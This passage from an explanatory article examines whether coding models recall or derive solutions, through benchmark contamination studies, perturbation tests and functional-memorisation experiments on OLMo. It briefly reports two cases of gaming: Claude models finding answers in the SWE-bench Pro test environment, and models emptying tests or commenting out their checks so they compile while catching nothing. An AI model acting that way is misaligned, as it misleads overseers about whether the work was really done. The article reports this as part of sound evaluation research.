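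Narrow tests also distort the evidence on the ceiling claim. A test that accepts only the maintainers' design rejects others that are as good or better, so the score measures resemblance to the human fix. Other tests are too weak and accept incorrect patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests and found that one in five patches previously counted as solutions were wrong.

### Naming the file from the issue alone

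In OpenAI's probing, the questioner already had the answer. A withheld-information test avoids this by removing something a model needs to work out the answer and checking whether it answers correctly anyway. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, without the code or a list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a file path in the gold patch.

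OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified. The last column of the table leaves out issues that mention file paths or import statements, because these could reveal the answer.

| Source of the tasks | o3, all issues | o3, no paths or imports in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
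| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

The other models show broadly the same pattern. The paper's abstract gives 53 percent as the highest score outside the benchmark's projects, although its chart shows 56 for Claude 4 Opus. Liang and colleagues interpret these results as memorisation both of particular tasks and of the 12 projects in general.

The results fit memory of specific issues better than familiarity with the projects. o3's score fell from 76 percent on the benchmark to 59 percent on newer issues from the same projects, and only four points further on issues from other projects. Claude 4 Opus scored 56 percent on both the newer issues and the other projects. Familiarity with the 12 projects therefore seems to add little beyond what the models know about any popular Python project.

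Part of the fall has other explanations. Engineers chose the Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, which make the file easier to name, so some of the difference between the first two rows would appear even without memorisation. The outside projects include PyTorch, which has thousands of files to choose from, and the paper does not compare the size of those projects with the original 12. Liang and colleagues also tried refactoring tasks, on which o3 scored 43 percent, but those instructions average about 15 tokens, compared with 451 for a Verified issue.

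A correct answer can also come from knowing how a project is organised, which is a legitimate skill and not a sign of contamination. Django, for example, keeps its username checks in a file called `validators.py`, and a developer who has worked with Django for a year would look there first. This test can't separate that kind of knowledge from memory of a particular fix.

The researchers ran two further tests for memory of the code itself. In one, they deleted the functions that the gold patch had changed and asked models to rewrite them, given the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also occurred in the gold patch's version. For Claude 4 Opus, this share was 34.9 percent on Verified, 18.2 percent on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9 percent on other projects. Much of the overlap may come from memory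 of the old code, because a fixed function usually shares most of its lines with the faulty one. On Verified, Claude models' answers overlapped more with the fixed version than with the faulty one, but only by a few percentage points.

In the other test, models saw only the lines of code just before each change and had to write what came next. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6 percent of tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7 percent. Some changes are a single predictable line, and the researchers ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so it is unclear how many matches would occur by chance.

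None of these tests measures how much memory raises a model's score when the model can read the whole repository. Chen and colleagues came closer by renaming files and functions and rearranging code without changing what it does. Four models' scores on Verified fell by 6 to 14 points. The researchers analysed the extra steps that two of the models took on the changed code, and more than 80 percent of those steps went into exploring the project. The same changes did not affect GPT-5.4 mini's score on 110 tasks newer than the model, but it solved only 19 of them in either version, so its score had little room to fall.

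### What a lower score on SWE-bench Pro proves

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Models scored much lower on it at first. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 80.8 percent on Verified and 53.4 percent on Pro.

That gap of 27 points does not measure how much of the Verified score came from memory. Scale AI designed Pro to be harder, with longer tasks, and Verified contains only Python, so even a model that remembered nothing from either benchmark would do worse on Pro. Scores also depend on the software that connects the model to the repository. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 mini solved 38.3 percent of the tasks with a plain command line and 50.7 percent with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

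Pro's tests also have faults. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 random tasks. Many tests barely checked the required behaviour. One passed only solutions that repeated a bug from the project's original code, in which an operator meaning "is not one of" returned false for a value that was not in the list. A commenter who had checked the whole set wrote that some tests measure a model's "ability to read maintainers' minds (or to have memorized them)".

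OpenAI later audited Pro itself. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. In one broken task, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

By then the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The highest possible score would be about 70 percent if every broken task were unsolvable, but some have such weak tests that an incomplete fix passes. Models also passed some tasks by finding the answer in the test environment. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that two Claude models did this in more than 12 percent of the runs that auditors reviewed.

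A fall in score would be stronger evidence of memorization if the two sets of tasks were equally hard and equally well tested. Researchers aim for this when they compare problems from before and after a model's training cutoff. OpenAI's probing provides better evidence that Pro is less contaminated. The same method found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

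### What laboratories report now

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists coding scores of 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9 percent on FrontierSWE v2, but no SWE-bench score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* features Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has changed the bug-fixing and feature-writing part of its coding index three times since May 2026, first by removing SWE-bench Pro in June.

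The newer benchmarks protect against contamination in different ways. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 unpublished tasks based on real open-source projects. It grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it, using a list of criteria as well as tests, which should make the score depend less on guessing a particular name. Terminal-Bench publishes its tasks and solutions, so a model can easily learn them in training. Artificial Analysis therefore has a judge model read everything the agent did and reject any passing attempt that reproduces a graded value the agent never computed, which should catch some memorized answers.

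FrontierCode also checks for cheating and gives no credit to an agent that looks up the original change online. The task descriptions are private, but the original changes come from open-source projects, so a model that learned one of these changes in training could write it from memory. The check would probably not detect this.

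## Newer, reworded and altered problems

Researchers without access to a model's training data can still change a problem and see how the answer changes, as with the altered constants in the inverse square root function. Four kinds of change are common, and each can lower the score for reasons other than recall.

| Change to the problem | What recall predicts | What derivation predicts | What else could lower the score |
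|---|---|---|---|
| A newer problem | A fall at the model's own training cutoff | No fall, if old and new problems are equally hard | Newer problems are harder |
| The same problem reworded | A fall, unless the model still recognises the problem | The same score while the meaning survives | The new wording is unclear, or the first success was lucky |
| A similar problem with a different answer | The old answer | The new answer | The new problem is harder, or the change looks like a typing error |
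| Code or language rules the model has not seen | The usual rules, or poor results | Correct use of the rules supplied | The task is long, or the model lacks facts about the project |

### Problems published after the cutoff

Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, tested GPT-4o on 1,191 exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. GPT-4o solved 63 percent of them. LeetCode numbers exercises in the order it adds them, and the model's accuracy on medium and hard exercises fell as the numbers rose, meaning it did worse on newer ones. The researchers concluded that the model probably relied on memory.

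This is weak evidence because the slope has two possible explanations. Older questions have had more time to collect published solutions, so recall would produce such a slope, but it would also appear if the site's hard questions gradually got harder. The analysis separated questions only by LeetCode's three difficulty labels. LeetCode also counts how many human submissions pass, which could have shown whether people struggled with the newer questions too.

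*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) controls for changes in question difficulty, though it concerns forecasting and not code. Models had to forecast events as if they did not know the outcome, and their error was measured as the squared gap between forecast and outcome. GPT-5.1's error jumped at its training cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's jumped at its own cutoff four months later. The models' average error rose from 0.11 before the cutoffs to 0.24 after them, while human forecasters did about equally well on both sets of questions (0.232 and 0.243). A change in difficulty cannot easily explain a jump that comes at a different date for each model and doesn't affect people.

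*Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten models predicted the output of LeetCode solutions from before and after the models' training cutoffs. DeepSeek-Coder 33B, a model from 2023, scored 46.8 percent on the older solutions and 34.5 percent on the newer ones, while GPT-4o fell only from 91.2 to 89.4 percent. Three reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, scored between 98 and 100 percent on both sets. However, new solutions contain many old programming patterns, so a model can score well on them without handling very unfamiliar code.

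### The same problem in other words

Jo and colleagues also took 750 questions that GPT-4o had solved and had it replace up to three keywords in each with synonyms. Its accuracy fell from 100 percent to 93 percent with one word replaced, and to 91 percent with two or three.

The starting figure is 100 percent only because the researchers left out every question the model failed. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness. If a model solves a question nine times in ten and researchers select it after one success, the model will still fail one retry in ten with the wording unchanged. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since the model failed 56 questions after the first synonym and only 14 more after the next two. Asking the original questions a second time would have measured the effect, but the paper doesn't describe doing this.

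*Memorize or Generalize?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on 226 short Python tasks from a public benchmark. All four scored slightly higher when GPT-4o had paraphrased the tasks, but lower when it had scrambled letters and capitals, as in "fnid teh area oF A R3cT4nglE". On the scrambled tasks, the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, fell from 61.5 to 47.3 percent. Scrambled words break into unusual tokens, which makes a task harder to read whether or not the model has seen it before.

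A steady score on paraphrases doesn't rule out recall either, because a model may recognise a problem from very little of its text. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the text five models needed, using 20 of the oldest LeetCode questions and 20 from March 2025, which were newer than all the models. They damaged each question at ten levels of severity by adding typing errors, deleting words or cutting off the end. Once the requirements are gone, a model should be able to solve the question only if it remembers it.

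At the 30 percent level, the models lost 5 percent of their original score on the old questions and 49 percent on the new ones. Above the 70 percent level, they solved the old questions in 122 of 900 attempts and the new ones in none of 900. Four researchers who looked at samples thought they could understand none of the coding questions above the 50 percent level. All five models solved one question from the words "Given a signed 32-bit integ", the start of an exercise about reversing a number's digits.

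The new questions were harder even when intact, and a hard question may depend on more of its details. But difficulty can't explain how a model solves a question whose requirements are missing, so this is strong evidence of contamination. It is weaker evidence that the models remembered code. They clearly remembered the questions, but a model that recognises the digit-reversing exercise can easily write a fresh solution.

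### A small change that alters the answer

A slightly altered version of a known problem can test whether a model is reciting a memorized solution, because a model that recites will answer the original problem instead. A well-known LeetCode question asks for the combined median of two sorted arrays. Sendyka and colleagues wrote a variant that asks for the median of each array separately and doesn't say that the arrays are sorted. All five models they tested returned the combined median.

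This looks like recall, but there was also some reason to read the variant as a mistake. As printed in the paper, its sentence about running time breaks off after "should be", so it resembles a damaged copy of the famous question. The researchers also wrote a variant that asks which of the two arrays is longer. All five models solved it when the text was clean, but three answered the median question instead when the text was garbled. The most famous question that fits is a reasonable guess when the text is unreadable.

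Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o change the logic of each solution and then edit the task as little as possible to match. Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 61.5 to 44.2 percent, while that of a similarly sized Llama model rose from 40.7 to 42.0. One original task asks for the area of a rectangle given its two sides, and the altered version gives the perimeter and one side. With a perimeter of 14 and a side of 3, the other side is (14 − 6) ÷ 2 = 4 and the area is 12. The original solution, repeated unchanged, would multiply the two inputs and return 42. Qwen2.5-Coder's solution did not halve the difference, which gives 24. This looks more like an algebra slip by a model that was adapting its solution than like memorisation, which is how the paper presents it.

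The researchers also measured how closely the structure of the model's code matched the original and altered solutions, with higher scores meaning greater similarity. Qwen2.5-Coder's answers to the altered tasks were closer to the altered solutions (0.230) than to the original ones (0.157). After 20 rounds of fine-tuning on the original tasks, its answers were closer to the original solutions (0.499) than to the altered ones (0.234). Deliberate memorisation is therefore clearly visible in the code, and the model did not show this pattern before fine-tuning. The paper still gives the untuned model a "memorization score" of 0.100, the highest of the four, but that score comes entirely from lost accuracy, which harder tasks would also cause.

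Yang and colleagues controlled better for the possibility that altered programs are simply harder. They changed one operator, number or keyword in a program so that its output changed, then asked models to predict the new output. Suppose a function finds the largest number in a list, and the change turns "greater than" into "less than". For the list 5, 8, 3, the right answer is now 3, but a model that relies on the familiar function will still answer 8. The researchers call this reversion. They also made the same kind of change to randomly generated programs, which no model is likely to have seen. If small changes simply made programs harder, scores would fall on these programs too.

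| Model and release date | Common list functions, original | Common functions, changed | Reversion on changed functions | Random programs, original | Random programs, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, November 2023 | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, November 2024 | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 87.2% |
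| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 100% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

The changes made almost no difference to the random programs, so difficulty cannot explain the fall on common functions. The older models based their answers partly on what such functions usually do. They had not necessarily memorised a particular text, since a programmer who skims a sorting function can make the same mistake.

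In a second experiment, models saw both versions of a program and chose the one they were more confident about. o3-mini chose the original 97 percent of the time for common functions, but only about half the time for random programs. So it still recognised familiar code, but this no longer led it to wrong answers.

### Language rules that contradict habit

Researchers can also alter the programming language. They can ask for a program in a different existing language, but a model has usually seen plenty of code in that language too. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models the complete rules of a small language based on C. In one version, the rules swapped familiar meanings, so that + subtracted and − added. In another, symbols from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the usual operators and keywords. The models had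 to predict the final value of every variable.

The researchers first used multiple-choice questions to check that the models could read the rules, and most models got nearly all of them right. On programs adapted from human-written code, with a median length of 19 lines, o3-mini scored 100 percent under the normal rules, 84 with the unfamiliar symbols and 41 with the swapped meanings. GPT-5-mini scored 99, 94 and 79, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100, 94 and 97. Most models did worse with swapped meanings than with unfamiliar symbols, which suggests that what they had learned about the usual meanings interfered with applying the new rules. Karpathy described much the same problem with agents that kept misreading his unusual code.

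Accuracy also depended on how the rules were written. The figures above are for a notation that describes execution in fairly large steps. With swapped meanings, the open reasoning model QwQ was 71 percent accurate in that notation and 7 percent accurate in one that defines the same behaviour in smaller steps, a difference that habit alone does not explain.

On randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines, even Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69 percent under the normal rules to 26 percent with swapped meanings. A small rise in errors per step could explain this fall, so the model may still have been following the new rules nearly all the time. The median program takes 190 steps to run. If errors were independent, a model that went wrong on 0.2 percent of steps would finish about 69 percent of such programs correctly, and one that went wrong on 0.7 percent would finish about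 26 percent.

### Tests for code that was never public

In real software, the closest equivalent to an unfamiliar language is a company's private code. In *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation*, Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein (2026) had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder write tests for two databases, LevelDB and SAP HANA. LevelDB is open source, so the models had almost certainly trained on it, while SAP HANA is commercial and its source code is private. The researchers put small faults into each program and measured the share that the tests caught, called the mutation score.

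On LevelDB, all four models scored 100 percent when they had only the source code. On SAP HANA, the best score was 10.25 percent, by GPT-5, and the best score rose to 25.14 percent when the researchers added the files that the code depends on. A reduced set of SAP's own tests scored 30.41 percent.

The added files more than doubled the scores of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini on SAP HANA, but made little difference on LevelDB. Much of the original gap therefore came from missing information about how SAP HANA's parts fit together, which a newly hired engineer would also lack. The results give limited support to the coverage form of the ceiling claim, because the models did better on the project in their training data, but they don't show that the models could only repeat tests from that data. The SAP HANA component was also more than three times as large as LevelDB. The researchers studied only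 one component and ran each set-up twice.

The perfect scores on LevelDB are hard to interpret. One generated test printed in the paper closely follows a human-written one, so some recall from training data is likely. But LevelDB's full human-written test suite scored only 52.79 percent, so copying it could not have produced a perfect score. Qwen3-Coder's tests also ran only 63 percent of LevelDB's lines. Tests can't catch faults in lines they never run, so the score presumably leaves out faults in the other 37 percent.

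The researchers also gave models up to ten attempts to repair tests that failed to compile. On SAP HANA, the models increasingly emptied the tests or turned their checks into comments, so the tests compiled but caught nothing. This is a failure to do the task properly rather than recall of training data.

### A score for sensitivity to small changes

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tried to turn such experiments into a single measure. They assume that a memorised answer fails abruptly when the question changes slightly, while an understood one degrades gradually. They make five increasingly altered versions of each input, by paraphrasing a description or giving variables random names, and collect several answers to each version. If *m*ₖ is the average score at level *k*, and level 0 is the original, then

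sensitivity = the largest value of *m*ₖ − *m*ₖ₊₁, for *k* from 0 to 4

Suppose one model's average scores are 0.90, 0.87, 0.83, 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25. The drops are 0.03, 0.04, 0.53, 0.03 and 0.02, so its sensitivity is 0.53. A second model scores 0.90, 0.77, 0.64, 0.51, 0.38 and 0.25. It loses just as much in total, but in equal steps, so its sensitivity is only 0.13. (One of the paper's equations defines *m* as distance from the correct answer, which would reverse the sign. Its algorithm uses performance, as here.)

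The researchers applied the measure to eight open models with 7 to 33 billion weights and to 19 benchmarks.

| Task | Typical sensitivity | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Describing code in words | Below 0.3 | None reported |
| Writing code | Mostly below 0.4 | StarCoder on APPS, about 0.8 |
| Writing tests | 0.4 to 0.7 | None reported |
| Repairing bugs | 0.5 to 0.8 | Defects4J, 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Finding security flaws | 0.4 to 0.8 | CVEFixes, below 0.1 |

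StarCoder's training data included APPS, a collection of programming problems, and CodeContest, another benchmark in the study. The measure gave StarCoder a much higher score on APPS than on the other benchmarks, so it appears to have detected the model's exposure to APPS but missed its exposure to CodeContest.

The low scores on Defects4J and CVEFixes surprised Djiré and colleagues, because both are old public collections of real bugs and fixes that other researchers had often suspected were in models' training data. They suggest that models may have learned general patterns from these bugs. They also suggest that a passage may have appeared so often in training that a model tolerates changes near it without understanding the code any better.

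The second explanation is at least as plausible, because damage lowered accuracy less on the old LeetCode questions than on new ones. The fine-tuning experiment by Chen and colleagues also supports it. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy was 23 percent lower on scrambled tasks than on the originals. After 60 rounds of training on the originals, it was only 11 percent lower. Memorisation had made the model less sensitive to noise, although the measure is based on the assumption that memorisation increases sensitivity.

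A model that does badly throughout can also get a low score. For example, if a model calls every function insecure, renaming the variables won't change its answers, so its sensitivity is zero. The low scores therefore don't rule out contamination of Defects4J or CVEFixes. Djiré and colleagues say that high scores may come from gaps in a model's knowledge instead of memorisation.

### Whether the gaps have closed

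On short programs, most reasoning models now do nearly as well on newer, reworded or altered problems as on familiar ones. Yang and colleagues found almost no reversion in these models by early 2025. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested whether reasoning models could judge if programs would ever stop, and on one benchmark, replacing the names in the code with neutral ones did not worsen their results.

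*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) altered a benchmark in which models predict the output of short functions, either by changing the inputs or by rewriting the code without changing what it did. Most scores fell slightly, but GPT-5.2's fell substantially. Extra instructions about error cases raised every other model's score on the original benchmark but lowered GPT-5.2's, so GPT-5.2's results may depend unusually heavily on the prompt.

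*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) gave open coding models an easier version of the swapped-operator test. The models only have to decide whether a program runs or stops with an error and, if it stops, which rule it breaks. Each unfamiliar symbol is a single token, so they do not lengthen the prompt. The models still did especially poorly when the rules changed.

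The newest models in any of these experiments did much better, on a different task. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can follow a stated meaning of "not" in logic programs. Take two rules, that Ann attends if Bob does not, and that Bob attends if Ann does not. Whether Ann attends depends on the convention in force:

- If it is enough for her to attend in one consistent outcome, the answer is yes.
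- If she has to attend in every consistent outcome, the answer is no.
- Under a convention with three truth values, the answer is undefined.
- Under the usual procedure of the language Prolog, the program never finishes.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly for all 120 programs under all four conventions. The older o4-mini scored between 81 and 100 percent, depending on the convention, and three open models scored between 31 and 74 percent. When the prompt named no convention, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers on every program, so they share a default, but they followed other conventions when the prompt specified them.

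Logicians published these conventions decades ago, so both models had probably learned them in training. The programs were newly generated, however, so the models could not have recalled the answers. Their perfect scores are good evidence that they can apply a known rule to new material, but not that they can follow newly invented rules. The main test also used programs of roughly one size, so it doesn't show whether these models would make mistakes on long programs with swapped operators, where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most often.

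Nearly all the evidence that the gaps have closed comes from tests in which a model reads a program and predicts what it does. Writing a program to altered requirements is a different task, and the experiments cited here that test it used models from 2025 or earlier.

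## The same logic in different code: functional memorisation in open models

Researchers who alter a problem to test for recall usually have to guess what the model saw in training. But a few developers publish their training data and copies of the weights from different points in training, so researchers can take a function from the data and compare the model before and after it trained on that data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for thousands of functions in five programming languages.

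Functional memorisation occurs when a model reproduces the behaviour of a training function in differently written code. If the model renames the variables and turns a chain of conditions into a lookup table, even 12-gram containment, which counts shared 12-token sequences, will find little. Comparing behaviour can suggest memorisation where there is none, because any two correct sorting functions return the same results.

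### The definition

The test uses a target model, which has trained on the function, and a reference model, which is as similar as possible but has not. Both receive the same prompt. The function counts as functionally memorised if three conditions hold:

- The target model's version behaves like the original on at least 80 percent of the test inputs.
- The text of that version scores below 0.75 against the original on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many short token sequences two texts share.
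- The reference model's version behaves like the original on fewer than 80 percent of the inputs.

The share of inputs on which two functions *x* and *y* behave alike is their functional similarity:

similarity(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*) × Σₖ [Exec(*x*, *I*ₖ) = Exec(*y*, *I*ₖ)]

*N* is the number of inputs and *I*ₖ is one of them. The bracket is 1 if both functions end in the same state and 0 otherwise. Exec covers everything an outside observer could notice, including the returned value, errors, printed text, changed data, files written and calls to other parts of the program. Two functions that agree on nine out of ten inputs have a similarity of 0.9.

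The reference model is meant to rule out obvious solutions, since it should produce those too. Ideally, researchers would train many models on random subsets of the data. For each example, they would then take the average accuracy of the models that trained on it and subtract the average accuracy of those that did not. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this formal measure of memorisation from earlier work. If the two averages were 0.9 and 0.2, the memorisation would be 0.7. Training that many large models costs too much, so Meeus and colleagues used one model of each kind.

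### Running functions from real projects

Most of the results concern OLMo 3, an open model with 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions. The reference was a copy saved before midtraining, a later training stage that uses more carefully selected data, and the target was a copy saved after it. The researchers also compared earlier and later versions of two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder.

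The researchers chose functions of 10 to 50 lines. They then used a small Llama model to judge whether each contained logic that its owner would want to keep confidential, such as a pricing rule. They instructed it to reject textbook algorithms, coursework and solutions to programming puzzles. Between 7 and 10 percent of the functions passed, and the researchers kept 5,000 from each dataset, or fewer for Rust and Go.

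The prompt contained up to 250 tokens of the code before the function and the function's signature, which gives its name and the types of its inputs and output. It did not include the original description of what the function does. Each model completed the function by choosing the most likely token at every step.

Real functions seldom run on their own, because they depend on other files, databases or web services. The researchers had a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, build stand-ins for whatever was missing. The agent wrote ten inputs intended to reach every branch of the original, without looking at the models' versions, then ran all three functions on them. A result counted only if the original ran on at least eight inputs, those inputs exercised 80 percent of its lines, and they produced at least two different outcomes. The procedure worked for about 90 percent of the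 functions. When the same model had to write the inputs and the missing code without being able to keep trying as an agent, it worked for only 12.8 percent of the Python functions tested.

### How often it happened

Between 0.3 and 3.4 percent of the selected functions met all three conditions. The target models also reproduced 0.3 to 1.0 percent nearly word for word when the reference models did not.

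For the larger OLMo model, text matching missed 92 percent of the functions that the behavioural test flagged. The behavioural test also missed copying, since 67 percent of the functions that text matching flagged did not behave like the original. In one case, the model reproduced a function for looking up book ratings almost exactly, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but the functional similarity was zero because the model wrote a variable name where the original had a secret access key.

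The larger OLMo model had functional memorisation rates 20 to 70 percent higher than the smaller one. Its rate was 3.4 percent for Rust and C, and about half that for Java and Go. StarCoder and CrystalCoder had rates of only 0.3 to 0.5 percent, but they were worse at programming and may have failed to write working versions of functions they had partly memorised.

Repetition in the training data also mattered. For each Python function, the researchers separately counted near-duplicates with similar text and those with different text but similar meaning.

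| What the larger OLMo model wrote | Average near-duplicates in text | Average near-duplicates in meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text as the original | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| The same behaviour in different text | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

This fits the idea that a model learns exact wording from repeated text, and learns logic from seeing it written in many different ways. If so, removing duplicate text before training, as developers routinely do, would not prevent functional memorisation. But the middle row includes functions that the reference model also got right. Some of these functions may have many near-duplicates because they perform common tasks, which also makes them easier to guess.

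The agent took two to five minutes to run each function, so Meeus and colleagues also tried asking a language model whether two functions were equivalent. The best judge caught 68 percent of true matches and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. But true matches are rare. If 20 of 1,000 Python functions truly match, it would flag about 14 of those and 10 others, so roughly four in ten of its flags would be false. It works better for choosing which functions to run than as a replacement for running them.

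### A cinema queue, credit cards and commission rates

The prompt for one of the Java functions contained little more than its name, `Tickets`, and a list parameter named `peopleInLine`. In the original, a cinema ticket costs $25, customers pay with $25, $50 or $100 bills, and the till starts empty. The function returns "YES" if the clerk can give everyone the correct change and "NO" otherwise.

For the queue 25, 25, 50, the clerk hands back one $25 bill, so the answer is "YES". For 25, 100, the second customer is owed $75 and the clerk has only $25, so the answer is "NO". The target model's function gives both answers. The reference model's function counts how often a bill is larger than every earlier one, and returns "2" for both queues. Over 11 inputs, the target's function matched the original every time, and the reference's matched it once. But the target's code is structured differently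 from the original, with a BLEU score of only 0.05.

Meeus and colleagues describe this as a specific business rule, but it comes from *Vasya*, a public exercise on the puzzle site Codewars, so the filter should have rejected it. The result is still good evidence that the model learned something specific, because nobody could work out the ticket price from the function's name. It is weaker evidence that the model remembered a solution, because the model may have recognised only the exercise, as with the old LeetCode questions.

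The training data's C function for identifying credit cards mistakenly returns "AMEX" for any card number whose first two digits are 34 to 37, although American Express cards start only with 34 or 37. According to the paper, the target model's version used 34 and 37. It matched the original on nine of ten inputs, and the tenth may well have been a card number starting with 35 or 36. If so, the test counted a correction as a failure to match. The prefixes are public facts, so the model could have learned them elsewhere. The exact labels, such as "AMEX" in capitals, are better evidence of recall because the prompt did not contain them.

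The clearest example of memorisation is a Python function that takes a city and a sales volume and returns a commission rate, because the cities and rates can't be inferred from the signature. The target model produced the original's Bulgarian cities, Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. For Varna, it also gave the original's rates of 4.5 percent on sales up to 500, 7.5 percent up to 1,000, 10 percent up to 10,000 and 13 percent above that. The reference model produced made-up flat rates for American cities.

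The target's code around that table was worse than the original, which rejects an unknown city with a clear error message. For an unknown city, the target's version returns a rate of zero if sales are at most 500 and crashes if they are higher, because it tries to read a second rate from a list that contains only one. A model can therefore memorise a function's content accurately and still introduce a new bug when it rewrites the code.

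### Memory or improved skill

The target model was also better at programming than the reference. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, OLMo 3 32B solved 37 percent before midtraining and 51 percent afterwards. Some functions may therefore count as memorised because the target could work them out and the reference could not.

A Go function from the study shows how this could happen. It limits how many requests a program accepts, using a standard technique in which an allowance refills over time and each request uses one unit. The target model wrote this correctly, while the reference model subtracted the refill instead of adding it. The target may have memorised that function, or it may have learned the technique better from many others (technique recall). The comparison cannot distinguish the two. Testing both models on functions neither had seen would show how often skill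 alone produces such a gap, but the paper reports no such control.

Earlier exposure creates an opposite bias, which lowers the count. One of the two main data sources, Stack-Edu, was also part of OLMo's original pretraining, so the reference model had already been trained on some of the functions. Any function it had memorised failed the third condition and was not counted. It is unclear which bias is larger.

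A reference model trained without only that one function would not be ideal either. If the data contained 83 other versions of the same commission table, the model would learn the table anyway, and the test would fail to detect memorisation. Leaving out the whole midtraining stage avoids much of this problem but widens the difference in skill between the two models.

The percentages also apply only to the functions the filter selected, which were fewer than one in ten of those sampled. The prompts used the original surrounding code, which a programmer working on an unrelated project would rarely supply. The percentages therefore don't show what share of a model's everyday output is functionally memorised.

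The results also provide little evidence about the ceiling claim, because many of the selected functions contain arbitrary rules, which a model can only get right by remembering them or being told them. For example, a model can't improve on a company's commission table, because the correct table is whichever one the company uses. By contrast, a programmer can understand why a sorting method works, adapt it and perhaps improve it. The study was designed to exclude such methods, although a few got through.

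### Why outsiders cannot test a closed model

Only the developer can run this comparison properly on a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The researchers needed the training data to choose functions that the target model had seen, and an earlier copy of its weights to use as a reference. Companies rarely release either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) acknowledges that tools that search for the source of generated code also need access to the training data.

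A company that suspects a model has learned from its private code can prompt the model with a function's signature and compare how the generated code and the original behave. Without a reference model, though, it can't easily tell whether the model memorised the function or produced similar code without having seen it. An older model from the same developer is a poor substitute because it is usually worse at programming and may have trained on the same code. The best evidence available from outside the developer is a match on arbitrary details, such as unpublished commission rates, although the model could have learned them from a leaked copy elsewhere.

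### Tracing answers to training documents

A reference model can show that a later stage of training made the difference, but not which documents did. Search tools such as *OLMoTrace* (2025) find documents that share exact wording with an answer. Influence functions get closer to causation by estimating how much the model's probability of giving an answer would change if a particular document had been missing from its training data.

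Retraining the model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so the method works from the finished model. For any text, one can calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on that text. If *g*(*q*) is the gradient for an answer and *g*(*d*) the gradient for a document, then

influence(*d*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*d*)

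The matrix *H*, called the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights change. Without *H*, the formula multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. Suppose a model has two weights and the answer's gradient is (1, 2). A document with gradient (3, 0.5) scores 3 + 1 = 4, so learning from it should help the model to give that answer. A document with gradient (2, −1) scores 2 − 2 = 0 and should make no difference.

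*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used such estimates to rank five million training documents for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

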